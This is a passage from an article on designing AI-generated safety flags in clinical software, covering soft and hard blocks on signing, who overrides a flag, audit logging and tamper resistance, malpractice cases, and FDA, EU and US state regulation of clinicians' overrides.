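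Better reading comprehension won't fully solve this. *“I Know Where to Look,” But Does the LLM?* (2026) found that language models generally interpreted patient notes well, but technical and clinical staff needed hours of discussion to decide which notes a model should read. In the English primary-care study, Normand and colleagues found 42 patients for whom the model recommended action too early, including cases where it relied on past information without checking that it was still current.

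A hard block would delay aspirin when the man most needs it to keep the stent open, and a pharmacist reading the same sentence would have no better idea what it meant. The doctor can ask him whether he has ever reacted to aspirin. The screen should show the sentence and its date, and let the doctor mark the allergy as confirmed, wrong or still uncertain. If the doctor confirms it, the software can add it to the allergy list and treat later flags like those for any other known allergy. If the doctor marks it as wrong, the same sentence should not trigger the flag again.

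A designer can apply this distinction to AI flags in general by separating those based on a current, coded fact from those inferred from free text. Both may carry the same severity label, but the inferred flags should be measured separately and usually need a lighter block.

### Who should have the last word

The best reason to leave the final decision with the treating clinician is that the record is never complete. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. A well-tested AI system recommends full-dose anticoagulation. The doctor, who has heard about the patient's bad experiences with these drugs, prefers to monitor the clot without treating it. The guidelines allow either course, so the disagreement doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake.

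The clinician also has to explain the decision to the patient. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study from 2026, several cardiologists and patients wanted clinicians to check AI results and overrule them where necessary. If a pharmacist or software can stop the plan, the doctor may have to explain a choice they didn't make. Doctors might also take less care over their drafts if they expect someone else to catch errors.

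However, the person who made a mistake is poorly placed to notice it. A soft block sends the problem back to the same doctor, whose beliefs and queue of patients haven't changed. In the interview study, cardiologists said they would rely on the AI system when it agreed with them, a sign of confirmation bias. At Penda, physicians judged most of the responses to red flags unjustified, even though the advice was usually sound. A pharmacist may not know the patient, but hasn't already committed to the plan.

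Kempt and Nagel propose a rule for AI-assisted diagnosis that follows this reasoning. The doctor proceeds if the AI system agrees and otherwise consults another physician. Many doctors seem to find this acceptable. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, about 53% of respondents would request a third opinion if an equally accurate AI system disagreed with the physician. If the AI system were more accurate than the physician, about two-thirds would request one, and only about one in nine would follow the AI without doing so.

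Requiring a colleague's opinion on every safety flag would send far too many orders to a second person. A diagnostic system assesses every case, and its disagreements with the clinician may be informative. But with a flagging system that is right 15% of the time, colleagues would have to review about six sound plans for every unsound one. The law article *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) acknowledges that second opinions take resources and can add subjectivity. It suggests automatic escalation to human review in high-stakes cases, particularly when the AI system reports low confidence or high risk. Low confidence is a good reason for a human to check an AI diagnosis that someone is about to act on. But when the AI flags a doctor's plan, low confidence is a reason to let the plan go ahead, unless the possible harm is very large.

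The appeal to clinicians' knowledge is persuasive when a good reason to proceed could exist outside the record, as with the lung clot or the old note about aspirin. It has little force for daily methotrexate in arthritis, because nothing the patient could tell the doctor would make that dose safe. Clinicians have also never had complete control over what happens after they sign an order. A pharmacist can refuse to dispense a drug and a nurse can refuse to give it, so a hard block often only brings forward a conversation that might have happened anyway.

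A second person should therefore have to agree when the harm is grave, the flag is usually right and the patient can safely wait. In other cases, the treating clinician should be able to proceed, with a later review if the harm develops slowly enough for one to help. When the hospital requires a release, the reviewer should speak to the doctor before refusing it, because the deciding fact may not be in the record. Pozzi and colleagues add that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right. In the warfarin case, the doctor might be right to keep the antibiotic and the pharmacist might be right to worry about bleeding. After a five-minute call, they could agree to keep both drugs, lower the warfarin dose and order a blood test on day three. If they still disagree, a named senior doctor should decide quickly, because the patient is waiting for treatment.

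## Building the block into sign-off and recording what happened

Even if a hospital chooses the right block, small decisions in how developers build it can undo that choice. Suppose a doctor gives a reason for continuing warfarin during a three-day course of the antibiotic, and someone then extends the course to seven days. If the software still accepts the original reason, the block no longer protects the patient, and if the log records only a click, nobody reviewing it will see that the reason was given for the shorter course.

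### From raised to signed

A flag passes through several states, and the software should store each change with a time and a name.

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Raised | The checker has produced the flag for one version of the draft |
| Shown | The flag has appeared on a named clinician's screen |
| Acknowledged or justified | That clinician has confirmed seeing it or given a reason |
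| Released | A second person has given permission to proceed |
| Resolved | Someone has edited the draft, and a new check no longer finds the problem |
| Signed | The document is final, and the log keeps the flag's last state |

Most flags skip some of these states. A soft block needs no release, and a doctor who fixes the problem at once may not need to justify anything. An edit may also move a flag back from "justified" to "raised".

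A program can raise a flag that the clinician never sees. Under HL7's CDS Hooks standard, an outside program returns its flags as "cards", and the record system can choose whether to display them. The record system can report that a clinician accepted or overrode a card, but it sends no report if the clinician ignored it. The log kept by the outside program's vendor will therefore look the same whether a doctor ignored the warfarin flag or never saw it. The record system has to log which cards it displays, and such a record would have helped Penda after the infant's death.

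### Penda's timing problems

Penda first tried running AI Consult only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the pharmacy or the laboratory. Testing showed that this was too late. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back. After several versions, Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished typing in an important field and left it.

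The new timing caused a loop of pop-ups. A clinician might still be typing the clinical notes when a red flag appeared about an earlier field. Acknowledging that flag made the software check the half-written notes, which could raise another red flag to acknowledge. Engineers found the fault in testing and stopped acknowledgements from starting a check.

Another problem appeared only in real clinics, where responses slowed as simultaneous requests increased and flags arrived too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work at every clinic. Engineers then rewrote the code so that calls returned in under three seconds on average. Penda also judged a fast model more useful than a slower reasoning model that might handle difficult cases better.

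The first screens displayed nothing when the check found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a flag was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

A three-second delay is tolerable while a clinician fills in the next field, but at sign-off the clinician can only wait. HL7's target for CDS Hooks programs is about half a second, which a language model reading a whole summary may not meet. Even when the average response time is acceptable, some calls can take much longer.

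For a discharge summary, it is probably best to check early but block only at sign-off. The software can check the medicines when the doctor leaves that field and show any flag as a notice at the side. A result is then usually ready by sign-off, and the software needs to check again only if something has changed. Early checks have to allow for unfinished drafts, though. A doctor who has just chosen the antibiotic may be about to write the follow-up plan, so the early notice should name the interaction but not mention a missing blood test.

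Better timing doesn't help if the clinician writes up the visit afterwards. Some Penda patients had already gone to collect their medicines before the clinician documented the visit, so Penda coached clinicians to write during it. A hospital that often completes summaries after patients have left has the same problem. A block on the summary can't stop patients from taking tablets they already have at home, so someone would have to phone them.

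### The test at sign-off

The test below covers soft and hard blocks. The five-second limit is only an example.

```
when a user presses Sign:
    V = the draft and the patient data, frozen at this moment
    flags = unresolved flags from earlier checks
            + flags from rule-based checks of V

    result = the stored AI result for V, if there is one;
             otherwise run the AI check on V, waiting up to 5 seconds
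    if there is no result, or it is an error:
        log "V not checked by AI"
        show the notice "AI safety check did not run"
    otherwise:
        add its flags, merging any that repeat a known problem

    for each severe flag F:
        if an edit has resolved F, go to the next flag
        if F has a soft block and this user's answer covers V,
            go to the next flag
        if F has a hard block and another person's release covers V,
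            go to the next flag
        if F has an emergency release that covers V,
            go to the next flag
        show F, log the display, and stop without signing

    sign V
    save V with every flag, answer and release
```

The freeze at the start matters because a colleague may edit the draft, or a new test result may arrive, while the check is running. Without it, the doctor could sign text that the software never checked.

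### When an answer stops counting

An acknowledgement, justification or release should apply to one flag and one version of the input, which includes both the draft and the patient data that the checker read. If a new INR of 5 arrives, the doctor's earlier reason for continuing warfarin may no longer be good enough, even though the summary hasn't changed. HL7 lists advice based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of CDS Hooks.

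It is better to reopen a flag only after a material edit, which is one that could change the right answer. For the warfarin flag, this means a change to either drug, its dose or duration, the planned blood tests, the latest INR or the patient's kidney function. Reopening every flag after any edit is simpler and safe in theory, but a doctor who corrects a spelling mistake would have to answer the same question again, and would soon learn to do so without reading it.

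Designers can't write such a list for a problem that only an AI model would notice. A reasonable default is to reopen the flag after any change to the medicines, allergies, diagnoses, test results or follow-up plan, or to a passage that the flag cites. Another AI model could judge whether an edit is material, but if it missed a material edit, an old answer would be treated as current. Fixed rules will reopen some flags needlessly, but anyone can inspect the rules.

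AI flags vary between runs, which creates two further difficulties. The same problem may come back in different words, so the software should match flags by the drugs and the type of problem to spare the doctor from answering twice. A flag may also vanish from the next run even though nothing has changed. In the pseudocode, an earlier flag stays open until someone answers it or an edit resolves it, so a doctor can't get rid of it by pressing "Sign" again.

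An edit that only hides the evidence, such as deleting the sentence about the anticoagulation clinic, shouldn't resolve a flag either. After such an edit, the software should ask whether the patient takes warfarin and correct the medication list if he doesn't.

Severe flags should not have an "acknowledge all" button. If there are three flags, one click would record three decisions when the doctor may have read only one warning. Most of the legitimate need for such a button goes away if the software merges duplicate flags, such as those raised when the summary and the prescription both contain the same drug pair. If doctors still ask for the button, the hospital probably has too many severe flags.

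### Trainees, co-signers and emergencies

A trainee should answer flags under their own login. A senior doctor who co-signs should see each severe flag with the trainee's answer, then respond separately. The pseudocode requires this because it checks for an answer from the person who is signing. The same check covers handovers, where a doctor who takes over a draft shouldn't be able to sign it using a colleague's acknowledgement. In Penda's 2025 study, 1,166 of 40,745 visits involved clinicians from both groups, mostly because of shift changes, and handovers within a group would add to that number.

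If the hospital wants a senior doctor to agree before the author can proceed, it should require that doctor to release the block. A co-signature the next morning is too late to protect a patient who goes home tonight. The doctor who releases the block must not be the author and must use a separate login, so wards with shared accounts can't use this design safely.

An emergency release, which lets a doctor pass a hard block alone, should apply only to the blocked drug and should alert a pharmacist and a senior colleague. The software should log it as its own type of response, and the doctor should enter the reason by the end of the shift. The hospital should review every use. If most uses aren't emergencies, the normal release is probably too slow.

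### When the AI check fails

Clinicians who used the earlier version of Penda's tool, which ran when they pressed a button, told Obong'o and colleagues that it was hard to use when the network failed or the system hung. The researchers recommend contingency plans for such disruptions. If a check at sign-off stops working, the hospital must either let doctors sign without it or hold documents until it works again.

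The software first has to recognise when a check has failed. In CDS Hooks, a program with no advice returns an empty list of cards, while one that can't obtain the data it needs returns an error code. A developer could treat both as "no flags", and a doctor would then see no warning on a summary that hadn't been checked. A response that breaks off halfway should count as a failure too.

The argument for letting doctors sign is that most documents are safe. Suppose an outage affects 200 summaries at the imaginary hospital, where 1% of summaries contain a severe problem. Holding them all would delay about 198 sound summaries to check two dangerous ones, and the checker might miss one of them. Some of the delayed patients would be waiting for medicines.

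The case for holding is that doctors may have come to rely on the check, so a summary written during an outage could be less safe than one written before the hospital had the software. If outages are common, doctors may also start to overlook the notice. Holding makes most sense when the treatment can easily wait and a mistake would be grave, as with chemotherapy planned for the following week.

During an outage, it is better to let clinicians sign most documents, with a visible notice that looks nothing like the green tick. The software should queue each unchecked document, check it when the service returns, and send any severe flag to a named pharmacist who can phone the ward or the patient. Rule-based checks should keep running on the hospital's own system, so that a hard block on daily methotrexate can still work without the AI.

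### A complete log for the warfarin case

The hospital's choice for this flag was a justification, followed by a pharmacist's review before the patient leaves. An invented log might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Dr A leaves the medicines field and a check starts | Draft 6: warfarin 3 mg daily, antibiotic for three days; last INR 2.4 |
| 14:02:13 | The model raises a severe flag | Flag text: the antibiotic can raise the INR; evidence: medicines list and "attends anticoagulation clinic"; model, prompt and settings |
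| 14:02:14 | A side notice appears | Shown to Dr A; no answer required yet |
| 14:09:20 | Dr A presses "Sign" and the block appears | Draft 7, with no INR test planned |
| 14:09:52 | Dr A justifies the flag | "Keep both drugs and test INR on day three"; warfarin cut to 2 mg; test order; draft 8 |
| 14:12:05 | The consultant asks for a longer course | Draft 9: three days changed to seven; flag reopened |
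| 14:13:10 | The block appears again and Dr A answers | Second test ordered for day seven; draft 10 |
| 14:13:40 | Dr A signs | Full text of draft 10; no release needed |
| 14:31:00 | Pharmacist B reviews the answer | Agrees; patient still on the ward |
| Next day, 10:05 | The clinic moves the first test to day four | Old and new text; who made the change; new copy sent to the family doctor |

Now suppose the patient returns on day eight with a bleed, and the log holds only "acknowledged: yes". An investigator could not answer any of these questions from it:

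| Question | Fields that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the flag concern warfarin or something else? | Flag text and severity |
| What information did the model have? | Evidence cited and input version |
| Has the hospital changed the checker since? | Model version, prompt version and settings |
| Who saw the flag, and when? | User and time shown |
| Did Dr A only click "Seen", or give a reason? | Time and type of response, and the reason |
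| Did the answer come before or after the longer course? | Version that the answer covers |
| Did anyone else agree to the plan? | Name and time of the release or review |
| What did the family doctor receive? | Final text |
| Did the plan change after signing? | Later changes, with names and times |

With the full log, the investigator can see that Dr A booked two tests and that the clinic postponed the first. They can then ask the clinic whether the patient attended and what the result was. With only the short log, the investigator might conclude that Dr A ignored the warning.

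The log has to keep the flag itself, because a second run of the model may not reproduce it. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide to recording the use of AI in health data, lists this variability as a challenge of AI. Model and prompt versions are still worth storing, since they let an investigator test how often the same input produces the flag. Agweyu and colleagues report the GPT-4o release and randomness setting used in the Kenyan trial, and the developers kept the prompt under version control.

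The trial also shows why a log should record what appeared on the screen rather than what was supposed to appear. A temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, which led to 45 protocol violations before the team corrected it. Anyone who checked only the list of assigned clinicians would have wrongly concluded that AI Consult was unavailable during those visits.

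Logs kept for other purposes can contain much less detail. The log that Obong'o and colleagues analysed held seven items: a visit number, whether the clinician had used the tool, the type of prompt, the clinic, the date, the number of uses and any thumbs up or down. These were enough to measure how quickly use grew, but not to find out what the advice was or whether anyone followed it.

ONC, the American agency that sets certification criteria for health-record software, has asked for somewhat more. Its *Decision support interventions* (2025) required the feedback that some decision-support tools collect to include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user comment, the user, the date and the location. In the warfarin case, those fields would show that Dr A kept both drugs, but not which draft the answer covered.

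### Protecting the log from changes

Someone facing blame for a bleed has a reason to alter the log. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) required that the software itself be unable to change, overwrite or delete entries, and that it be able to detect whether anyone had altered the log. Detection matters because an administrator with direct database access may be able to bypass the software. If the software let users switch logging off, it had to restrict that ability to a limited set of them.

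Under ONC's guidance, the log also had to support a "forensic reconstruction" of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart and capture changes to users' privileges. Privileges matter for hard blocks because an investigator may need to know whether the person who released a block had the right to do so that day. ONC's *auditing actions health information* let developers choose the format as long as the log could identify the information before and after a change, for instance through a pointer to the original.

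One common way to detect tampering is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the time of Dr A's answer, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system with different administrators. Corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones in place. All the computers also need synchronised clocks, or the log may show an answer before the flag it responds to.

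None of this makes the entries true. If Dr A used a colleague's login, the log will faithfully preserve the wrong name.

A hospital shouldn't rely on certification alone for these protections. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the tamper-resistance criterion for removal, and the final rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The hospital should check the current list and write the protections it wants into the contract, along with a requirement that every flag carry an identifier. CDS Hooks makes the identifier optional, but without one it is hard to match the vendor's record of a flag to the hospital's record of the response.

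### Privacy, monitoring and storage

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping a log. Penda's system made more than 8,000 model calls a day. If each entry took 20 kilobytes, a year's log would come to about 58 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Storing each prompt once and referring to it by version saves more space.

Privacy is harder, because the log copies some of the most sensitive parts of the record. HL7 warns that prompts and other inputs may contain patient data and need protection. The team in the Kenyan trial removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before sending anything to the model. A hospital can do the same and use its own system to store the key that links each request to a patient. It should also limit who can read the log, record each time someone does, and set a date for deleting entries, subject to any legal duty to keep them.

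The log also lets managers monitor individual clinicians. Penda's coaching depended on individual figures, but a manager could use the same figures to punish the doctor with the most overrides, who may simply have the sickest patients. Clinicians who fear this might accept bad advice or reword notes until the flag clears. The hospital should decide before launch who can see individual figures and for what purpose, and a person should read the cases behind a figure before anyone acts on it.

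The remaining question is whether the flag belongs in the patient's record. The next clinician needs to know that the doctor chose to keep both drugs, and why. If this is recorded only in a technical log, a family doctor might stop the antibiotic or cancel the blood test. But copying every flag into the record would fill it with false alarms, and a mistaken "possible aspirin allergy" could mislead a doctor years later.

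The best solution is probably to split the information between the summary and a separate log. The summary should state the clinical decision in plain words: both drugs continued, warfarin reduced, INR tests on days three and seven. The log should contain the flag's wording, the model version and the time of each click, with an identifier linking it to the summary.

If the software writes part of the summary, such as the line about the blood tests, the record should also show that AI was involved. HL7's guide requires a label on any data that AI has influenced, but makes details such as the model, the prompt and the human reviewer optional. The label alone doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the text, so the separate log is still necessary.

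## Who answers for an override

If the man in the warfarin case has a bleed on day eight and sues, his lawyer will probably ask for the log. The log could help or hurt the doctor, depending on what the doctor did when the flag appeared. The hospital and the software maker may also have to answer for the harm, since the hospital chose the block and the maker built the checker.

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues must generally prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A dispute about an override will often be about the breach, meaning whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. A flag is evidence on that question but doesn't settle it, because the flag may be wrong or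 the doctor may have had a good reason to proceed.

The table gives the likely arguments, though the law varies from place to place.

| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor clicked "Seen" | Must explain the decision later, with no note of the reason | May have to defend a flag that it knew doctors closed unread | Can point out that the warning appeared |
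| The doctor gave a reason | Can show a judgement, if the reason was sound and any promised test took place | Must explain what it did with the reasons it collected | Can make the same point |
| A pharmacist released the block | Shares the decision with the pharmacist | Answers for the pharmacist's workload and instructions | Answers for any misleading information in the flag |
| The block delayed a drug the patient needed | Has a good defence if they sought a release promptly | Answers for choosing the block and staffing it | May answer if a false flag or a fault caused the delay |

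In Philadelphia, doctors apparently forgot to phone the pharmacist. If one of the four delays had harmed a patient, the doctor might have been held responsible for leaving the order unfinished, and the hospital for a design that made this easy to do.

### Lawsuits over rule-based alerts

After Kevin Carrozza's doctor prescribed him a quinolone antibiotic in April 2015, the software at a CVS pharmacy in Massachusetts showed a "hard stop" because it listed him as allergic to quinolones. The First Circuit's *Carrozza v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc.* (2021) recounts that the pharmacist checked Carrozza's profile and found statements from Carrozza that he had no such allergy, as well as prescriptions for quinolones in 2008, 2009 and 2010. CVS policy left the decision to the pharmacist when the records conflicted, so the "hard stop" was really a soft block. The pharmacist dispensed the drug, and Carrozza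 had an allergic reaction.

The courts ruled for CVS without a trial. According to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Ignores “Hard Stop” in Computer* (2021), Carrozza's expert, an allergy specialist, called the override a breach of the standard of care but admitted under oath that he didn't know the standard for pharmacists. CVS had reports from a pharmacist and two physicians supporting the override. The ruling establishes only that Carrozza had no qualified expert to testify that the pharmacist was wrong, not that the pharmacist was right. Still, CVS's experts could point to the pharmacist's search of the profile in defending the override, which they couldn't have done if he had only clicked through the alert.

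Pharmacy Times' *Ignore Computer Alerts at Your Peril?* (2013) describes another case, in which staff at a pharmacy chain dispensed two drugs together despite an alert to contact the prescriber first. They neither called the prescriber nor warned the patient, who took both drugs for several months and then died of a heart attack. His widow's lawyers cited the alert. The chain argued that its only duty was to fill prescriptions accurately and that any warning was the prescriber's job. The judge refused to dismiss the case, because in many places a pharmacist may have to warn the patient or call the prescriber when the patient's history or other drugs make a prescription dangerous. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who releases a hard block makes a professional decision and may have to defend it.

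A clinic whose software has no flags can still be sued. hcn.health's *Physician Can't Evade Lawsuit Although He Never Even Saw Patient* describes a walk-in clinic with no software to warn about contraindicated drugs. A nurse practitioner there prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a woman who had written her sulfa allergy on the intake form, and the reaction put her in hospital for two weeks. Her experts criticised the lack of protocols to prevent such errors. The clinic and the nurse practitioner settled for $325,000.

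At least one software company has avoided liability for a prescriber's error. Brushwood, in *Court rejects liability of health information technology firm for alleged antibiotic overdose*, describes a Louisiana patient who sued the company that transmitted his prescription, alleging that it failed to detect an excessive dose. The court rejected the claim, but that company's business was passing prescriptions on to pharmacies. A company that sells a checker for catching dangerous prescriptions might find it harder to defend itself, especially if it had exaggerated the checker's accuracy.

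### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

These cases all involved rule-based alerts or no alert. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, so researchers have studied AI advice with invented cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

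In their version, an AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI advice and doctor's response | Dose given | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
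| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, presumably a slip.)

Among doctors who gave the same dose, American adults rated those whose dose matched the AI advice 0.42 points higher, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added 0.29 points, so agreeing with the AI system mattered about as much as following ordinary practice. Even the lowest-rated doctors scored above the midpoint of the scale.

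Experiments in radiology found larger effects. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share was 72.9% when AI had flagged the bleed. It was 50% when AI had also missed it, but the difference from 56.3% could easily be chance.

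Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A doctor who overrode a safety flag would similarly want jurors to know if only 15% of such flags are correct.

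The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's routine mattered. In both versions of the case, AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist still saw no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it once before and once after. A check at sign-off resembles the second routine because the doctor has made a plan before the flag appears, but only if the doctor then looks at the plan again.

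Participants in these experiments judged short written cases online, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. None of the experiments compared a doctor who clicked "Seen" with one who gave a reason or obtained a release.

### When software escapes regulation as a device

A separate question is whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the checker as a medical device. If it does, the maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January 2026, explains the four conditions that software must meet to qualify:

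1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

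A checker that reads prescriptions and discharge summaries can probably meet the first two conditions. The FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information, and its examples of software that can qualify include "drug-drug interaction and drug-allergy contraindication notifications".

The FDA's reading of the fourth condition reflects its concern about automation bias. A doctor who sees only "dangerous combination" has to trust the software or ignore it. If the screen also shows the source for the interaction, the date of the last INR, and the sentence about the anticoagulation clinic, the doctor can check the reasoning. The FDA also recommends explaining in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, and noting any missing data. The software in one FDA example was trained on 100,000 cases but still fails the fourth condition, partly because users can't tell which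 variables influenced the recommendation.

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the user is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define "time critical". A doctor preparing a discharge summary usually has time to check a warfarin flag, but the team treating the bleeding patient with protamine may not have time to check an allergy flag. Even so, the FDA includes allergy notifications among its examples of software that can qualify.

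### Whether a hard block can qualify

The guidance doesn't mention blocks on signing, so it leaves open whether software with a hard block can meet the four conditions.

The third condition is the main obstacle. Under the FDA's interpretation, the software must not give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and its maker must not intend it to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. A sign button that stays disabled until the doctor removes the antibiotic looks very much like a directive. The FDA also considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth condition. The doctor may understand the basis for the flag and disagree with it, but be unable to act on that judgement.

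A block that a pharmacist can release is easier to defend. The FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals, so a professional can still review the basis for the flag and make the final decision. The maker might also argue that its program only raises a flag and the hospital's record system does the blocking. That argument would be weaker if the maker advertised the block or switched it on by default.

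One allowance in the guidance could help with daily methotrexate for arthritis. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples, however, are recommendations that a professional reviews and finalises, so it is unclear whether the allowance covers software that prevents a doctor from signing anything else. A company planning to sell such a block should ask the FDA first.

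### Certification, the EU AI Act and England's safety standards

American certification rules for health-record software are about to require less information about AI tools. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its known risks, validation and performance. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools. The HTI-5 rule removes both requirements, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Most of HTI-5 takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027, under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

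A hospital that wants error rates, either to choose between a soft and a hard block or to defend a doctor in court, should therefore require them in its contract. The audit log rules probably survive. The investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The system must record events automatically, and organisations that use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hard block that no one can override would be difficult to reconcile with the power to disregard the output. A block that a pharmacist can release might comply if the pharmacist is the person responsible for oversight.

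An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for those within regulated products (originally August 2027). A checker that counts as a medical device would probably come under the 2028 date.

England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 requires organisations that use the software to assess and manage the risks of introducing and using it. For a hard block, those risks should include delayed treatment as well as missed warnings.

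Health bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law allow stricter duties, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use them. The current versions date from 2018, and focus groups identified AI governance as a gap in them. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

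### State laws on AI output and overrides

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1979, a bill on clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another on the same subject, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The April version of AB 1979, summarised in the California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support software, and that a licensed professional used independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. A block that forces the doctor to accept the software's change would fit poorly with that rule.

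The bill he vetoed, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians more directly. The California Legislature's *AB2575* would have made facilities tell staff that they could override the software when the standard of care required it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would also have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for overriding the software's output or relying on it. It would have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the software.

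California law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a hospital or software maker there can't use that defence, but it may still be able to blame the clinician who failed to overrule the AI.

Other states, including Maine and Arizona, have restricted autonomous clinical decisions by AI or required clinicians to tell patients about its use (Holland & Knight, 2026). In Congress, the proposed Right to Override Act would protect health workers from being punished at work for overriding AI recommendations (congress.wiki, *Right to Override Act*).

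Most of these measures are about clinicians who approve what an AI system has recommended. With a safety flag, the software checks the clinician instead. A doctor who considers a flag and rejects it is using the independent judgement that these laws are meant to protect, but the laws may do little to help the doctor if that judgement is wrong.

### Whether acknowledgement only moves the blame

National Nurses United, a union, supported AB 2575 partly because it would have made it harder for AI developers and hospitals to scapegoat the health worker who used the tool. Requiring doctors to acknowledge a flag raises a similar objection. A hospital can add a click at almost no cost, and, as at Penda, the doctor often leaves the plan unchanged. But if the patient is harmed, the log shows that the software warned the doctor. Because the doctor then bears more of the blame, the hospital and the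 software's maker have less reason to improve a bad flag.

False flags make the problem worse. Ridgely and Greenberg argue that software that overwhelms physicians with insignificant drug-interaction alerts is "inherently liability enhancing", because physicians tune out the alerts and the audit trail records that they did. In court, a lawyer would show the jury the flag that came before the injury and leave out the many false ones.

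Fear of blame may also change treatment. In the interview study *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice might affect their liability. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. Similarly, a doctor might stop a useful antibiotic because of a doubtful flag, protecting themselves but leaving the patient worse off.

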